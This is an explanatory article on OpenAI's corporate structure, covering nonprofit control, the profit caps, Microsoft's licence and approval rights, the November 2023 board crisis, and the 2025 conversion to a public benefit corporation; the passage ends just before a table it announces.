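# OpenAI's "Our structure" page: nonprofit control, capped profit and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence

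## The structure OpenAI built in 2019 and what its 2023 page promised

"Our structure" is a page on the website of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2023 the page explained how a charity controlled a business that was raising billions of dollars from investors, and it made five commitments. The charity would keep full control. Its directors would owe their duty to the charity's mission, and most of them would be independent. Investors could earn only up to a cap. The charity's board would decide when OpenAI had attained artificial general intelligence (AGI), which fell outside OpenAI's licences to Microsoft, its largest investor. *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the definition of AGI from OpenAI's account of its structure: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

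OpenAI's 2023 "Our structure" page became a reference because it publicly summarised private agreements, including the investor papers and the contract with Microsoft. Lawyers, economists and former employees who opposed OpenAI's later plan to restructure relied on it. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), their open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, cites the page as its source on Microsoft's lack of any right to AGI. OpenAI has since replaced the text at the same address with a description of a foundation, a public benefit corporation and ordinary stock, so links in articles from 2023 now lead to different promises.

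### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, did not want Google to be the one to build AGI, and they announced that their research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors gave $130.5 million according to the open letter, or $137 million, a third of it from Musk, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*. Altman had already suggested mixing charity with private reward in an email of May 2015, in which the technology could belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while the people working on it got "startup-like compensation if it works".

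By early 2019, donations were no longer enough to fund OpenAI's plans. On 11 March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which limited partners put in money and a general partner runs the business. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI called the new company a "capped-profit" company.

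The investor papers opened with a warning in a big purple box. Everyone who signed agreed that the partnership's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The Charter promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The 2019 post said OpenAI was willing to merge with such an organisation even if investors then received nothing. The for-profit company's operating agreement, which Crouse quotes, advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

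On the day of the launch, somebody asked Brockman online why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Brockman replied that OpenAI "needed to custom-write rules", and listed a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation.

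OpenAI also wrote in the post that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", and in the next sentence it committed itself "legally and personally" to the mission. On a fair reading, it promised to keep the mission but only hoped to keep the structure. The open letter quotes the commitment but replaces the sentence about updates with an ellipsis, which makes the 2019 promise look firmer than it was.

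### Who controlled what

By 2023 the partnership had grown into a chain of companies, which Crouse describes from OpenAI's own chart. The board of directors of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top. The nonprofit wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors. It owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company that did the work, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The chart no longer included the name OpenAI LP, as the Hacker News commenter dragonwriter noticed when paraphrasing the page.

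The design depended on separating profit from control. Profits went from OpenAI Global to Microsoft and to the holding company, which passed them on to everyone with a stake in it. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI Global through OpenAI GP LLC, in which only the nonprofit had a stake. An investor could therefore be entitled to a large share of the profits and still have no say in what the company built or released.

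In practice, Microsoft also had power over some decisions, according to documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that the technology news site GeekWire reviewed in early 2026. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion came with approval rights over "Major Decisions": changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board, but that its approval rights covered turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation.

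So the nonprofit could run the company on its own, but "full control" overstated its power, because it could not restructure the company, pay out profits or carry out a merger if Microsoft objected. The limit on mergers is hard to reconcile with the promise to merge with a safer rival at investors' expense.

The nonprofit at the top of the chain was also very small. In its tax return for 2023, *Form 990*, it described itself as "the governing body for all of OpenAI" and reported three voting directors, two employees, no spending on salaries and $22.7 million in assets. Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in the business in January of that year. The signatories of the open letter later asked the attorneys general to ensure that the board had a staff, a budget and regular information from management, which suggests they thought it had little of each.

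### The five commitments and the Senate testimony

In the order of the 2023 page, OpenAI committed itself to the following:

1. The nonprofit fully controls the for-profit subsidiary, through the managing company.
2. Each director must act to further the nonprofit's mission, and the principal beneficiary is humanity.
3. A majority of the board is independent.
4. A cap limits the profit that investors and employees can receive, and the nonprofit gets everything beyond it.
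5. The board determines when OpenAI has attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and commercial terms cover only "pre-AGI" technology.

Altman had already told senators most of this in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), written for a hearing on 16 May. The testimony gives its own list of five provisions to explain why OpenAI's "unusual structure" kept it on its mission: the nonprofit's status as the principal entity, nonprofit control, the directors' duty, the independent majority and the cap. Altman wrote that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors," and that "binding legal commitments" limited profits. He correctly added that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, but he left out the approval rights.

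The two lists differ on AGI. Altman told the senators, outside the numbered points, that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", which sounds like ownership. The commitment on the page was more specific about who would decide when AGI had been reached, but it went less far on what would follow, because excluding AGI from Microsoft's licences does not in itself transfer it to the nonprofit. The technology would stay inside OpenAI Global, and the nonprofit would govern it as it governed everything else there. The fifth commitment therefore depended on the first, the nonprofit's control of the for-profit business.

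The commitment to an independent board predated the 2023 page. In March 2019 the board had three members who worked for OpenAI LP (Brockman, Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and five who did not. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. In the testimony, Altman summarized this by saying that a majority of directors are independent and that independent directors hold no equity. Equity is a narrow test of independence. Reid Hoffman sat on the 2019 board as an outsider while his charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and Altman's summary leaves unclear whether a tie like that counts as a stake.

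### What a charity's directors owe, and who can make them pay it

Of the five commitments, the directors' duty had the most settled law behind it. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and may treat profit as the aim, while directors of a charity must serve the purpose in its founding document. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a charitable foundation, Delaware's supreme court held that those who control such a body have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". *Not for Private Gain* concludes from the same case that an act that plainly threatens the charitable purpose is outside the corporation's powers, and that a vote by directors with no personal interest in the matter cannot make it valid.

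The directors' duty therefore depends heavily on the wording of the nonprofit's purpose, which OpenAI has stated in more than one way. The nonprofit's articles, as amended in April 2020, give its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In the tax return for 2023, which Altman signed, the mission is to *build* general-purpose AI that safely benefits humanity. Under the first wording, directors could in principle do their duty by slowing or even ending OpenAI's own work, if they judged that humanity would be better off. Brockman took that view in a 2019 interview, saying "our goal isn’t to be the ones to build it". Slowing or ending the work would be much harder to defend under the second wording. A Delaware court would start from the plain text of the articles, so the broader reading is the stronger one.

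A charity's duties are harder to enforce than a business's. When directors of a business neglect their duty, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, and its beneficiary, humanity, cannot sue as a body. If any member of the public could sue instead, charities might spend their donations on defending themselves. American law mostly avoids this problem by making the state attorney general responsible for enforcement on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general has this role because OpenAI incorporated there, and California's has it because the charity keeps its assets there. In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, settled terms with OpenAI over its restructuring. His office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that he was acting "on behalf of the People of the State of California".

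Fellow directors and people with a special interest in the charity can sometimes sue too, and Musk went to court as a donor, alleging breach of a charitable trust. But in practice the duty to humanity had two enforcers, both elected or appointed officials who had many other responsibilities and did not routinely see what OpenAI's board was doing.

### How the profit cap worked

Altman told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that OpenAI capped profit because, with AI systems this powerful, "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". The often-repeated "100x" cap, set out in the 2019 post, limited returns to 100 times the investment and applied only to first-round investors. OpenAI said in the post that it would negotiate the cap with each partner in advance and expected lower multiples in later rounds. By 2021 Altman was describing the multiple as "single digits now", according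 to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which interprets this as the cap for new investors.

A first-round investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion, or 100 times the investment. If the stake would otherwise earn $600 million, the investor keeps all of it and the nonprofit gets nothing. If it would earn $1.5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the remaining $500 million. The nonprofit's claim was thus worth very little in most futures and an enormous amount in a few. Apart from that claim, it had hardly anything. Not for Private Gain's *November update*, citing reporting from 2023, puts its direct equity at about 2%.

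The cap protects the nonprofit only if it stays fixed. According to the same forum post, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the rule applied to the first-round cap, the multiple after *n* rises would be 100 × 1.2^n.

| Annual rises | Multiple | Most that a $10 million investor can receive |
|---|---|---|
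| 0 | 100 | $1 billion |
| 1 | 120 | $1.2 billion |
| 4 | 207 | $2.07 billion |
| 10 | 619 | $6.19 billion |

Every dollar above the first billion in the last column would come out of the nonprofit's share. A stake worth less than its cap would also never reach it if the stake grew by less than 20% a year, so a company with excellent growth might never owe the nonprofit any excess.

Evidence for part of the report came out in May 2026, when Musk's case went to trial in Oakland. GeekWire reported from the courtroom that a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board had a footnote showing a 20% annual increase, starting in 2025, that could roughly double Microsoft's return within four years. The rate and starting year match the 2023 reports, but the footnote concerns Microsoft's return. The figures of 207 and 619 hold only if OpenAI gave its earliest investors the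 same terms.

### Microsoft's cap and the $92 billion

*Who’s getting the better deal in Microsoft’s $10 billion tie-up* (Kahn, 2023) described Microsoft's own profit limit, based on documents that Fortune magazine had seen. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment ($1 billion from 2019, $2 billion from 2021 and the new $10 billion). It would then take 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion, after which its shares would pass to the nonprofit.

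Microsoft could receive a total of $105 billion, about eight times its investment. The cap of 100 times the initial investment applied to the investors of March 2019, but the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* attributes it to Microsoft, which first invested that July.

At those percentages, OpenAI would have to earn about $17 billion in profit to repay Microsoft's investment and about $188 billion more to complete the second stage, roughly $205 billion in total. OpenAI had projected a loss of $544 million for 2022. On assumptions that Kahn called hugely optimistic, with profits doubling every year, paying Microsoft off would still take a decade.

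The $92 billion figure also came up at the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target, and GeekWire reports that Smith's memo projected it as the return on $13 billion. It is almost certainly the same figure as the cap, because the amount, the investment and the month all match the terms Fortune saw. A fixed 20% annual increase also makes sense as a contract term that raises a cap, but very little sense as a forecast. Microsoft's planners seem to have assumed that OpenAI would do well enough to hit the cap. Four annual increases would have raised it to about $191 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the memo's figures on the stand and said that the return could just as easily have been zero.

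People disagreed from the start about whether caps this high limited anything. In July 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in an email that GeekWire found among the court documents that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". That was a reasonable view of a company with about 100 people and no products, but later figures make the caps look more restrictive. The columnist Matt Levine estimated that they totalled about $272 billion, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compares with talk of a stock market listing at $1 trillion. On those figures, a large part of the company's value would have belonged to the charity, though a 20% annual rise in the caps would have quickly reduced that share.

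Hood's other observation has proved more accurate. She wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its money mainly by selling it computing power through Azure, its cloud business, and the cap did not apply to that revenue.

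## The board crisis of November 2023 as a test of nonprofit control

The "Our structure" page was in the news a few days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had suggested at a panel that people should trust OpenAI over Meta because "OpenAI is owned by a non-profit". That was slightly wrong, since the nonprofit controlled the business but owned only a small part of it. Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI employee who worked with outside developers, replied on X by quoting the page, including the clause that excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences.

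The technology site VentureBeat covered the thread in a news story, which Fanatical Futurist reposted as *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023). VentureBeat reported that six directors would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, called this an unusual job for a board but thought it followed from the directors' duty to the mission. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also found it unusual but saw no legal obstacle.

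Casey was more worried about Microsoft. When a charity owns a business outright, no minority shareholder can object if the charity puts its mission first. OpenAI had a minority shareholder in Microsoft, whose interests "could directly conflict with the non-profit interest of the controlling entity". Casey added that managers must normally put profit first, and doubted that Microsoft would have agreed to waive that duty. But OpenAI's investor papers did put the Charter first, and Microsoft's approval rights did not cover the choice of chief executive.

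### From the firing to the return

Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With three outsiders on a board of six, OpenAI could keep the page's promise of an independent majority only by counting an employee as independent. The outsiders also could not remove Altman without help from an insider.

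According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and, at the board's request, compiled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he sent the resulting 52-page memo to the independent directors.

On Friday 17 November these four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job, but gave no examples. The directors justified the decision by citing OpenAI's structure, which they described as deliberately designed to advance the mission. They could use the nonprofit's control of the business to act on their duty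 to its mission without anyone else's permission, and they did so.

Microsoft found out minutes before the public did. The night before, the board had told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. According to court documents that GeekWire reviewed, she phoned Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Press reports at the time said Nadella had one minute's notice before the public announcement, but the court documents are the better evidence.

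Reporters explained the investors' lack of power much as the page did. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, quoted Karen Brenner of New York University, who said the board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally". OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, as shareholders of an ordinary company could have. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, reported that the venture capital firms were in an especially weak position because they had bought existing shares, had no board seats, and apparently had no "key man" clause, which protects investors when a named leader leaves.

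The first effective opposition came from staff. Brockman resigned on Friday, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed an internal estimate that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the OpenAI equity they had not yet earned.

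On Sunday, talks about Altman's return broke down. Murati had been pushing to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and colleagues. The remaining directors met Anthropic, a rival AI company, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed the merger talks at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, and said he had been "not excited" about the idea. The plan recalls the Charter's promise about safer rivals, but Microsoft could probably have refused to approve it.

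By Monday more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever changed sides and later voted for Altman's return. The "Our structure" page gave employees no say in who ran OpenAI. They had power because they could leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made leaving easy.

That Monday the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted a joking passage by the columnist Matt Levine that took the page's profit cap and nonprofit control literally. In it, OpenAI's investors "wailed and gnashed their teeth" but had no legal recourse. The nonprofit board paid them their capped return, said "bye" and went back to running OpenAI for humanity, until nobody needed any Microsoft products. Levine also pointed out that day that $13 billion of funding had essentially given Microsoft implicit control (Fortune, 2023).

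404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* quotes OpenAI's Tuesday night announcement of an "agreement in principle". Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the new board. Its other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, from the old board. Nobody outside the board could vote the directors out, so they had to agree to their own replacement.

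### Microsoft's part in choosing the directors

Altman had spent part of that Tuesday texting Nadella, Scott and Smith about candidates. GeekWire found the thread among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit. Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Scott's response to a candidate was "Strong strong no". Smith thought Summers was "too risky" because he was mercurial and would help decide Altman's future. Altman was willing to accept Summers anyway and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it".

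*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had been instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. GeekWire describes the messages as close to a "shadow veto".

OpenAI's structure page gave Microsoft no role in choosing the nonprofit's directors, but Microsoft executives commented on candidates as the new board was being chosen. They did not always get their way. The people Nadella and Scott turned down stayed off the board, but so did the people they suggested, and Summers joined despite Smith's objection. The exhibits recording these exchanges are also ones that Musk's lawyers chose to support their case.

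### Why the directors stopped trusting Altman

Musk's claims failed, as KTVU's *Live updates* recorded, but the case produced sworn accounts of why the board had acted. McCauley testified by video that she had joined a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. In one example, reported in The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*, McCauley said Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the launch of the model GPT-4 Turbo in India without a review by the safety board.

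Toner and McCauley had also testified in depositions that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Toner was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman answered that the release was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had talked for months about a chat product. He conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release.

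Toner gave a more personal example in May 2024. She had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, Fortune (2024) reported. The directors were already talking seriously about firing him. Complaints about Altman's honesty also came from outside the board. Murati, whom he had promoted and who helped bring him back, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

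These accounts expose a gap in the page's first commitment. Directors can make little use of their control if they do not know what the company is doing. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employee at the nonprofit before March 2026. The outside directors relied on Altman, the chief executive, for most of what they knew about the company, so doubts about his honesty called into question whether they could do their job at all.

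OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had accurately stated its reasons in public. It also found that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale criticised the directors for rushing, giving important stakeholders no notice, and firing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

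Boards may dismiss chief executives for conduct that falls well short of mandating removal. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said a nonprofit's board should dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The summary also does not settle whether Altman was candid, since an account can state the board's reasons accurately even if those reasons were mistaken. Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. The finding about safety can be consistent with the testimony, because the directors could distrust what Altman told them about a safety review without thinking the model was dangerous.

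### Did the nonprofit control OpenAI?

Some observers took the firing as proof that nonprofit control worked. Confino wrote that it was possible only because the directors had unusual power, and WilmerHale's finding on their discretion supports this. Four directors dismissed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups without asking its largest investor, as the page said they could.

Others thought the nonprofit's control was nominal. Gulf Times carried a commentary arguing that "the entire structure collapsed" once Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who would join him. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the nonprofit "entirely beholden to the forces of capitalism". Before the outcome was known, the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Mathews quotes, argued that OpenAI had in effect handed Microsoft control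 that no contract mentioned, because it trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres. Kahn wrote that if the board brought Altman back and resigned, that would prove the structure had failed.

Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued that the board "botched its role badly" but warned against blaming the structure, because somebody has to weigh the mission against the business. The evidence that the board mishandled Altman's removal is strong. Sutskever had thought about it for a year, but Murati had less than a day to prepare. The directors had 52 pages of evidence but published one sentence of explanation, and Nadella testified that he never got a clear answer about why they had removed Altman.

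A better explanation might have kept more employees on the board's side, but it would not have reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers or made Microsoft's job offer less attractive. Legally, the directors could still have held out, even if OpenAI did not survive. But most of the researchers would then have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology and answered to its shareholders. It is hard to see how that would have served the mission better, so the directors had a reason to give in that was unrelated to profit. The board had the power to fire Altman, but it could not make the decision last because it did not control the people and computers that made the company valuable.

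Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that private AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. They stood by Altman's dismissal, which they said followed from the board's duty to protect the company's public-interest mission. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, they argued that even a structure like OpenAI's had not withstood the pressure of profit. They also pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, according to Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

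Taylor and Summers replied four days later. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety had not been the reason for the firing, and wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They agreed that AI needs effective regulation. They wrote mostly about Altman's character and did not answer the argument about incentives, which would hold even if the chief executive were entirely honest. Altman's behaviour towards a new board, after he had lost his job over candour, is also little evidence of how he treated the old one. However, a single crisis at one company is weak evidence for a general claim about self-governance, particularly when the directors' own mistakes contributed to the result.

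### The board after the crisis

Altman formally returned on 29 November 2023. Meyer (2023) reported that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's venture capital investors would have seats on the enlarged board. OpenAI did give Microsoft a non-voting observer, who could follow the board's discussions. This was a substantial gain for Microsoft, which had learned of the firing only minutes before it was announced. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024.

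The new directors kept the old board's authority over management. In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, guidelines on catastrophic risks from AI that allowed the board to reverse the leadership's decisions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* noted that the board was also supposed to receive monthly reports on the work. This partly addressed the old board's lack of information.

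In March 2024, when the WilmerHale review ended, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and created a board committee on mission and strategy. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Zico Kolter joined later that year, which brought the board to nine. OpenAI listed all nine, including Altman, as "Independent Directors".

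## From capped profit to public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

Within a year of the crisis, the new board was preparing to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), replacing the structure its predecessors had used to fire Altman. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to weigh shareholders' interests, the stated public benefit and the interests of everyone the company materially affects. The Fletcher School points out that the board decides how much weight each gets.

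This commitment was weaker than OpenAI's existing one, which ranked the mission above profit and which two attorneys general could enforce. Only shareholders with a significant stake can sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit. Not For Private Gain (2025), the campaign behind the open letter to the attorneys general, knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier.

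### The plan to split the charity from the business

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) proposed that the public benefit corporation (PBC) "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the capped-profit company for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said this would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

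OpenAI's main stated reason for restructuring was that it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, a restriction the 2023 page had presented as a safeguard.

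Fortune reported that more than 30 people signed the open letter in April 2025, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) includes a table of six safeguards, drawn from OpenAI's own words in the 2019 announcement, the Charter, the Senate testimony and the 2023 page. The signatories concluded that the plan would remove the priority of the mission over profit, the duty that the attorneys general could enforce and, by default, the nonprofit's claim to AGI. The profit cap would reportedly go too, and OpenAI had not said whether it would keep the independent majority or the promise to help a safer rival. The signatories urged the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024. They argued that no amount of money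 could serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control of a leading AI company.

OpenAI could reasonably answer that costs had risen enormously since 2019. But higher costs explain why it wanted ordinary shares much better than they explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan within weeks.

### Keeping control and dropping the cap

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC and hold a large stake in it. Bret Taylor, the chair, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, later credited the decision to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but that the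 new plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise".

OpenAI may also have wanted to guard against a hostile takeover. In February, Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off such bids. Those rights would protect the nonprofit's directors as well as its mission.

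OpenAI dropped the profit cap. In his letter to employees, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many great AGI companies. Everyone would have ordinary stock instead.

Altman's argument is a weak reason for the public to give up the cap. In a crowded market, OpenAI's profits would be more likely to stay below the caps, which would then cost investors little. The caps were written for the case in which OpenAI came to dominate, and they would matter most then. The argument works better as a point about fundraising, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has little reason to accept a cap at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, supports that reading. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had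 turned down recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon.

The critics were not satisfied with the promise of control either. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain explained that the nonprofit had been running the capped-profit company as its manager, whereas a controlling shareholder mostly elects directors. Those directors would have to balance profit against the mission no matter who elected them. If the nonprofit fired one for favouring profit, the replacement would owe the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The campaign therefore asked for a certificate of incorporation that put the mission first in every decision. OpenAI eventually agreed to this for safety and security decisions.

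### The terms of the recapitalization

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, which has the same mission. Bonta and Jennings had agreed not to object in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 of them.

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special share class called Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also lets it remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the nonprofit chooses the replacements. Such a vote is hard to win because the nonprofit also holds ordinary shares, 26% of the total. If every share counts, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes. That percentage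 falls if the nonprofit sells shares or the PBC issues new ones.

Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that carry votes for directors. The nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which allows time for a review or a lawsuit but does not give the state a veto.

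On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk limits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

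How much protection this gives depends on what counts as "safety and security". Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the PBC's certificate does not define the phrase. The SSC's right of approval is in a contract that OpenAI has not published. Halting a dangerous model is clearly covered, but Not For Private Gain regretted that lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict, is not explicitly included.

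Several of the other conditions deal with information, which the board had badly lacked in 2023. The PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware does not require of PBCs in general. Its senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. It must also give the nonprofit the staff, technology and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any dispute about what that means.

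### What the nonprofit gave up with the cap

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. In January 2025, the figure reportedly under discussion for the nonprofit's stake was $30 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%.

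In exchange, the nonprofit lost its right to everything above the caps. A simple model shows when that was a bad trade. Let *V* be all the profit OpenAI ever pays out, and *C* the most that everyone with a capped claim could receive in total. Under the old structure the nonprofit received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. Under the new one it receives 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

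*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, so *V* = *C* / 0.74.

The nonprofit does worse under the new terms once profits pass that point, which is about $135 billion if the capped claims total $100 billion, about $368 billion if they total $272 billion, as Matt Levine estimated, and about $1.35 trillion if they total $1 trillion. The table gives the nonprofit's share in billions of dollars.

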